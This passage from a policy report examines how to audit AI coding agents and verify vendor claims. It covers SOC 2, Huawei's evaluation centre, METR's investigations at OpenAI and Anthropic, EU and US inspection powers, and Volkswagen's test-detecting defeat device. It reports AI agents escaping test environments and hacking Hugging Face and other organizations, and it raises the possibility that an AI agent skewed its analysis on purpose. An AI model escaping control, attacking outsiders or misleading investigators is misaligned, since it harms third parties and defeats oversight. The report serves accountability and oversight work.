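| Privacy assessment | Policies, contracts, data inventories and staff | Selected data flows | A judgment on whether practices meet a law or policy | Usually only on paper |
| Investigation of live behavior | Running systems, logs and staff | Sessions and time periods | Findings about what happened | Yes, if it is in scope |

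Business customers often ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects data. The company describes its own system and lists its controls, such as "a second engineer approves every change". The report must cover security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

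The auditor might test the approval rule by drawing 25 changes at random and looking for a second engineer's name on each. If one change in 50 had skipped approval, the sample would miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). A larger sample would reduce that risk, but it would not reveal Grok Build's uploads. The uploads went over an encrypted connection to the vendor's storage, so they would not necessarily have broken any control on encryption or access, and the vendor could have passed a SOC 2 audit while they continued.

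In a source-code security review, specialists look for flaws that an attacker could exploit, as Trail of Bits did in WhatsApp's system. They could also trace the switch through the code and find that the upload function never reads it. But the client would have to ask for this, because an upload that works as designed isn't a vulnerability. The reviewers would also need the values of the vendor's remote flags, because one of those flags permitted the uploads.

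A privacy assessment relies heavily on the company's own account of its data. A settlement with US regulators required Facebook to pay for an outside assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

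Only an investigation of live behavior would test the switch directly. An auditor could turn the switch off, run the client on a project containing a canary, and then search the vendor's storage for it. The auditor could repeat the search after the promised deletion date to test the vendor's claims about retention and deletion.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) is one of the best-documented cases of a vendor giving outsiders its source code. It opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government, which was concerned about Huawei's role in the country's phone networks.

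Huawei owned the centre, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products it examined. The evaluators needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, published a report each year. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that 39 staff produced 30 reports in 2020. Of these, 24 covered single products, five covered operators' networks and one covered software quality.

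The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the work went on. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), it advised the government that HCSEC had given the required assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018), it could give "only limited assurance". Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the Board's explanation that the "proper functioning" of the oversight had exposed areas of concern. The evaluators had probably learned more about Huawei's products, which are unlikely to have become much worse in two years.

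They found individual vulnerabilities and broader problems in how Huawei wrote and maintained its software. For example, Huawei did not properly control the security-critical software it took from other companies, and some of that software was due to lose long-term support in 2020, as Capacity Media reported. The Board's 2019 report described a product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. To fix a flaw in OpenSSL, a developer would have had to find and update every affected copy.

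The Board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, according to the law firm Skadden (2019). Source access helps to support this conclusion because evaluators can see whether a flaw looks like ordinary carelessness. The conclusion can't be certain, since a skilled attacker could plant a flaw that looks like a mistake.

According to Converge Digest, in 2020 the Board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned improvements. In its 2021 report, the Board found steady progress on specific problems from earlier years but "no overall improvement" in software quality during 2020.

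HCSEC also had trouble establishing that the code it read was the code running in British networks, a concern Commsrisk described. The NCSC wanted the centre to compile each product version from the source it held and check that the result matched the installed program. This was still a goal in 2018.

In its 2019 report, the Board blamed Huawei's build process. Huawei used outdated tools, some of which could produce different output from the same source, and it kept poor track of which component versions went into each product. The evaluators could not fix this themselves because the problem was in how Huawei made the products. The Board reported progress on matching in 2021, more than ten years after the centre opened. Huawei's later work on verifiable builds addresses the same problem.

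A coding-agent vendor could set up a similar centre, but at 30 reports a year it could not keep up with a client that changes as often as Claude Code.

### California's review of voting machines

HCSEC was a permanent centre that the vendor owned, whereas California ran a short, public review of voting systems in 2007. Its Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned University of California researchers to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The researchers had about two months with the source code and the machines. They published reports on all three systems and put details that could help attackers in confidential appendices.

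All three systems had serious flaws. The team that read Diebold's code concluded that one skilled person with brief access to a single machine could plausibly spread malicious code to other voting machines and a county's election servers. On August 3, Bowen withdrew approval for the systems and allowed counties to keep using them only under new conditions.

Each system had previously passed federal testing by laboratories that the vendors paid. The fees didn't necessarily make the laboratories lenient. The laboratories tested against a fixed standard, while the university teams looked for any way to attack the machines. But a reader who knew only that an independent laboratory had tested the systems would have trusted them far too much.

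California published its findings within weeks and immediately restricted the machines. HCSEC's evaluators spent years with Huawei's products and followed up old defects, but the Board could only advise the government. A short review like California's suits a decision about one version, but it would need repeating for software that changes all the time.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

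Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, joined as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting on July 29, and published their report on August 26.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. It restricted the investigation to June 26 through July 13, a limit Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, or the quality of its safeguards and planned fixes.

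The investigators got better evidence by pointing out gaps in what OpenAI first gave them. That was about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board.

To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a separate record of the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor checking a coding agent could similarly compare the client's upload requests with the vendor's storage logs. In this investigation, however, both sets of records came from OpenAI. The investigators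 could request data but had no direct access to the systems that held it, and they relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

METR had recently listed what it would want for a thorough investigation of such an incident. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers but could not run the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigation's scope excluded how the behavior arose in training.

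Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the analysis. They admit that the agents made errors, and that they could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis. An auditor using a vendor's model to review that vendor's code would face the same problem, and could reduce it by repeating some of the work with another company's model.

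OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore tell whether the conclusions depend on hidden evidence, which they can't do when a vendor edits a report without disclosing the edits.

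### METR's assessment at Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR had more time but could publish much less of what it saw. It studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its redaction statement that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

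| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period of work | Six days between July 29 and August 16, 2026 | August 12 to October 29, 2026 |
| People | Two METR staff and one contractor | Equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
| Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | About fifteen interviews |
| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 of free API credits | No fee; free tokens |
| Redactions | None important to the conclusions, beyond those noted | Most of the most informative evidence |

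The details of the Anthropic work come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

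Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said they protected commercially sensitive details. Outsiders can't judge this defense without seeing those details. Smaller redactions are possible, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement much like the one in the OpenAI investigation. Data about how fast a company is improving its models may be more sensitive.

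Inside access also let METR compare a public document with a private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible" the company had exceeded it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

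The public sentence sounded more certain than the private version, though it wasn't clearly false. An outsider could not have discovered this difference by testing the models. An auditor could compare a coding agent's privacy page with the vendor's internal data inventory in the same way. METR's two assessments didn't make this comparison because they didn't cover what the companies' products send from customers' machines.

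### Who pays and who sets the scope

An auditor who depends on the vendor for money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Companies pay for their own SOC 2 reports, although professional rules forbid the auditor from having certain financial and personal ties to the client. Huawei's ownership of HCSEC created a similar conflict, so the Oversight Board commissioned Ernst & Young to check every year that the centre could operate independently.

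The 2021 report shows why that check needed repeating. The Board was satisfied overall, but Ernst & Young noted that a letter authorizing the centre's work had arrived late. The Board also reported that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC analyzed, a restriction that can weaken an audit even if the vendor doesn't influence the auditor's conclusions.

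METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The free credits it used at OpenAI were worth less than 1% of that, and losing them would not threaten the organization. Losing access would do more damage, because METR can't investigate a company without it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

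METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic nonetheless announced in October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update also lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

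However, outsiders can't see any criticism that METR softened. In a footnote to their OpenAI report, Wijk and colleagues say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it is the pressure Gyges is worried about. Gyges is most convincing on authority, because Anthropic grants access voluntarily and can withdraw it, whereas some regulators have a legal right to inspect.

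Ajeya Cotra has a different reservation about calling this work auditing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. An auditor therefore has little to verify, and hiding evidence is especially harmful because it prevents other researchers from helping to develop better methods. This objection applies much less to agent scaffolds, because a claim like "This switch stops uploads" is precise and an auditor could test it with existing methods.

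### How soon an audit goes out of date

Audit findings can be months old by the time they are published. HCSEC's 2021 report covered work done between January and December 2020 and was published in June 2021. METR's review of the August risk report, published on November 5, covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. Such delays matter more when an audit is used to check a promise about what a product does today than when it investigates a past incident.

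A SOC 2 Type 2 report covering six months would span about 215 Claude Code version numbers, at the rate they advanced while its hidden marker was public. The report might still be useful, because the company's procedures could stay the same while the code changed. A source review or a test of live behavior would become outdated sooner.

The auditor can at least make the limits clear by publishing the version tested, its hash and the flag values in effect. For the upload switch, the auditor could ask the vendor to keep a protected history of every change to the relevant flags, and could check that history periodically. This would take less work than repeating the whole audit, though the auditor would need some way to confirm that the history is complete.

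### AI assurance levels

"Independently audited" can describe anything from a short test to years of inside access, so Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level covers time-limited audits of a system, similar to the outside testing that leading AI companies already allow. The highest requires continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and is meant to be strong enough to support international agreements.

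For decades, security engineers have used scales that rate how thorough an evaluation is. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven levels. The main benefit of such a scale for AI would be that a company couldn't present a brief review of documents it chose as equivalent to a long inspection with direct access to its systems.

METR's investigation at OpenAI would fall well short of the highest level, since OpenAI supplied the records and the work ended after six days on site. It still established a good deal about the incident. Many mismatches between software and its documentation are accidental, so an audit can be useful even if it couldn't withstand a determined deception. The highest levels matter more when a vendor has a strong reason to make a false claim.

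Users also can't tell from a level which claim the auditor tested. A company could earn a high level for its protection against model theft even if nobody checked whether its coding agent obeys a privacy setting. A certificate for a coding agent would be more informative if it named the setting tested and the versions and account types covered.

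## Regulators' inspection rights

METR could look inside OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed to it. Some public authorities can inspect a vendor without its agreement, and can punish a vendor that refuses access, lies or destroys evidence. To answer the open questions about Grok Build's uploads, an authority with full powers could order the company to hand over its storage logs, source code and internal messages about the feature. It could also question the engineers and forbid the company to delete evidence while it investigates.

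To act against misleading documentation, an authority needs a legal right to the evidence and a rule that the vendor may have broken. Laws that apply to AI agents often provide only one of the two.

### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT. A department of the Commission called the AI Office does most of this work. The powers have applied since August 2, 2026, a year after the companies' duties began, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission also publishes the Act's current text, article by article:

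- Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess whether the company complies.
- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if those answers are insufficient, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or to source code.
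- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under *Article 101*, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the rules, refusing access, ignoring a measure under Article 93, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

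The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to everything a company's own employees can use, including source code, model weights and the servers that host the model. It can also make the company turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to recognize a test and respond to it differently.

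In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation and there is a risk of serious damage.

### Whether these powers reach a scaffold

Articles 91 to 93 cover models but not the scaffolds around them, so an evaluation of the model would mostly exclude the client's uploads. It is more likely to cover instructions added by the server, because evaluators with access to the hosting servers might see the final prompt. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the duties that the European Commission enforces here have little to do with privacy pages. The Commission's list of these duties, meant for companies that build on these models and want to complain about a provider, includes technical documentation, copyright, a summary of the training data and, for the most capable models, large-scale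 risks, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

The AI Office also has powers over complete AI systems under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, and the new powers applied from August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the amended *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and its model, with exceptions for some uses, such as critical infrastructure. Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build meet this condition. When GitHub Copilot runs one of Anthropic's models, a national authority would normally be responsible.

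The powers over systems are in some ways stronger than those over models. Under *Article 75a*, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms during the inspection. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it, and keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. It can act on a complaint and use these powers before it opens a formal investigation.

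A 2019 EU product safety law also lets inspectors buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it, and the AI Office now has this power too. Its inspectors would not face the contractual risks that outside analysts face when they reverse-engineer client software.

These powers all serve to enforce the AI Act, which has few rules for an ordinary coding agent. The provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must not use certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. No rule plainly requires statements about telemetry to be true. The AI Office could therefore be entitled to inspect Grok Build's upload system and still find no violation of the Act. However, a company would risk a fine if it repeated a false public statement in answer to an official request.

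Source code is harder to obtain for systems than for models. Under *Article 74*, an authority can get a system's source code only if the system is high-risk, which includes AI used to select job applicants or grade students. The authority must also need the code to check whether the system follows the rules for high-risk systems, and must have already tried testing and reading documents without success. Coding agents generally aren't high-risk. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. For systems built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028. Until the rules apply, an authority has little use for its power to obtain source code.

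### Other European laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits the problem better because it requires companies to tell people accurately what they do with personal data. Companies that violate this duty can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, carry out audits, and get access to premises and equipment.

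The GDPR applies only to personal data, but a code repository usually contains some. Git records the name and email address of everyone who commits a change, so each history that Grok Build uploaded probably included personal data, even if the code had none. A data protection authority could ask where that history went and compare the answer with the privacy policy. The authority would have a weaker case over an undisclosed instruction to recommend the vendor's cloud service, because such an instruction needn't involve personal data.

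The Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the offices of the largest online platforms and search engines, interview people and demand explanations of algorithms. Coding agents aren't platforms, so the law matters here mainly as an example. In January 2026, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about the Grok chatbot until the end of the year, and later that month it opened a formal investigation. In December 2025, it had fined X €120 million, partly because the blue "verified" checkmark misled users about what X had verified. Grok Build's "Improve the model" switch raised a similar problem, because the switch did less than its label suggested.

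The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually suit agent scaffolds best. It covers software sold in the EU, together with any remote processing by the manufacturer that the software needs to work. From December 11, 2027, products may process only the data, personal or not, that their purpose requires. A client that uploads whole repositories without needing them could break this rule even if its documentation mentioned the uploads. Authorities will also be able to demand internal documents about a product's design and development. Only the reporting duties apply so far. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

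### Deceptive statements under US law

The United States has no general law on AI products like the EU's, but it has long banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

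Under this test, statements in a vendor's documentation can be judged false. The FTC might argue that someone who turns off "Improve the model" reasonably expects the client to stop sending files it doesn't need, and that this expectation affects whether people use the product on private code. The company could answer that the label referred only to training. Claude Code's hidden marker would be a harder case, because three bits of data about a server address and time zone may not have affected most users' decisions.

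Disclosing a practice in the small print isn't always a defense. In 2009, the FTC took action against the retailer Sears over software that Sears had paid customers to install. Sears told them the software would track their "online browsing", but it also collected data from secure sessions, including bank statements and prescription records. The FTC called this deceptive, even though Sears had fully described the tracking far down in a license agreement.

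In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the video-call company Zoom. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants can decrypt a call, but it kept keys that could unlock customers' meetings. It had also installed a hidden web server on Mac computers that stayed after users deleted the app, which a security researcher exposed in 2019. Zoom settled and had to accept an independent assessment of its security every two years.

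The FTC gathers evidence with civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can require the company to sign an order, as Zoom did, and seek fines if the company breaks it.

| Law | What an authority can demand | Does it cover a false statement about a coding agent? | Status in December 2026 |
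|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | Documents, model access, source code | Only if the statement concerns a duty in the Act | In force |
| AI Act, systems | Records, staff explanations, access to premises | Only if the statement concerns a duty in the Act | In force, but most high-risk rules postponed |
| GDPR | Information, audits, access to equipment | Yes, if it concerns personal data | In force |
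| Digital Services Act | Inspections, interviews, explanations of algorithms | Generally no, because agents aren't platforms | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Internal design and development documents | Not directly, but it limits unnecessary data processing | Main duties start in December 2027 |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Documents, written answers, testimony | Yes, if it is misleading and affects customers' decisions | In force |

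### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

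On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), the agency said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but didn't name them. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had broken into three organizations. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

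Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the escapes. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about its reach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

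The European inquiries concern whether the companies kept their agents inside the test environment, not whether Claude Code or Codex matches its documentation. Safety incidents also prompted the FTC's demands, but the privacy policies and marketing materials it requested could be evidence for a case about misleading statements. Neither the FTC nor the Commission has announced such a case about a coding agent.

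### US law and the pending bills

Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, and these developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers a false statement about telemetry only if the statement concerns catastrophic risk.

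Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could order evaluations of advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is the closest of the three to a permanent right of inspection.
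- The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July already included independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

All three focus on dangerous models, so an evaluator working under one of them might never check a privacy setting. Their prospects are also uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

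The White House has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Supporters of legislation want the law to require audits instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

### How Volkswagen evaded inspection

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software could detect when they were being tested. Regulators measured the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases that the US limited to 0.07 grams per mile. They did this in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. The software recognized the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the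 emission controls up during the test and back down on the road.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from three diesel cars that they had driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
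| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory. The measurements did not show why emissions were higher on the road, and Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. It recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again in 2015 and still found excess emissions. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that reduces emission controls outside the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

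Independent testers found the discrepancy, but regulators used their control over sales to force Volkswagen to explain it. The AI Office has less leverage because coding agents don't need its approval before release, though the Commission can restrict the underlying model in some cases. Preserving evidence was also important. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice because employees had destroyed documents as the investigation approached.

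In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed about 900 versions of engine firmware and found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, covering eight years. Volkswagen's code compared the distance a car had traveled with the time since the engine started, and checked whether the result matched one of the official test schedules. This check was labeled as a function for engine acoustics, so its name would not have alerted someone reading the code.

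The researchers also found a suspected defeat device in a Fiat 500X. It cut back one of the emission controls about 27 minutes after the engine started, while the standard European laboratory test took about 20 minutes. Their program searched for known patterns, so it worked partly because Volkswagen's admission had shown people what to look for. In July 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency had opposed a copyright exemption for people who study car software, because it feared that owners would use the exemption to modify their engines.

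A vendor could recognize a regulator's test of a coding agent even more easily. If inspectors used an account that the vendor had set up for them, its servers could send that account different remote flags or a different prompt. Repeating the test would not help, as with any trigger that a test can't activate. Inspectors would do better to buy ordinary subscriptions under other names, record the traffic, and only then demand the server logs for those accounts. If the logs didn't match the recordings, that would be evidence that the vendor had given inspectors incomplete or false records.

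### Objections to inspection

Vendors worry that inspectors will leak trade secrets. The Commission has to keep business secrets confidential, and the experts it appoints must have suitable security. When a company is accused of breaking the AI Act, only named outside lawyers and experts can see other companies' confidential documents on its behalf, and they may not pass them on. These protections don't remove the risk, which is most serious for model weights and the methods vendors use to detect abuse. The concern is weaker for a client like Claude Code, which anyone can download and read.

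Confidentiality also limits what users learn. The Commission might confirm that a setting works without publishing the code or logs behind that conclusion, and users would have to trust the Commission as they trust METR. Evidence that the AI Office collects about AI systems can be used only to enforce the AI Act, so if its inspectors came across a privacy violation, a data protection authority might have to obtain the evidence again under its own powers.

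Some trade agreements restrict governments' demands for source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments from making access to source code a condition of selling software. It still lets regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation or inspection, as long as they protect it from disclosure. The agreement between the EU and Britain has a similar ban with exceptions, including one for regulators who protect users' safety online.

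The EU and the United States have no trade agreement that bans governments from requiring access to source code, so these clauses do little to protect OpenAI or Anthropic from the Commission. They could be a bigger obstacle to routine inspections. A law requiring every foreign vendor to submit its code before release might count as a condition of sale, while a demand that followed a complaint would be easier to defend. In 2023, the US government withdrew its support for such a ban in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted to keep room for regulation.

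Authorities may also lack people who can inspect this software. They can hire outside experts, but the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the vendor, looking back at least 12 months. This could count against METR, which has recently worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office can recover the cost of its work on a system from a company that has broken the rules, but this doesn't increase the supply of experts. Many questions about documentation don't require rare skills, though. cereblab captured Grok Build's uploads with a free proxy, and an inspector could repeat the test and then ask the company for its own records.

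Slow procedure is a more serious problem when software changes every few days. The Commission took two years from opening its case against X to fining it in December 2025. Under the AI Act, it must give a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

A vendor can still be fined under the AI Act's rules for models after removing a feature. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, starting when the conduct stops if it was continuous. An order to keep records can also save evidence from old versions, but it has to arrive before the vendor deletes that evidence, and users may want it deleted. SpaceXAI began deleting Grok Build users' code within days of the first reports. An authority could have let it delete the files but required it to keep a list of what it had deleted, when it had received each file and which employees had opened it.
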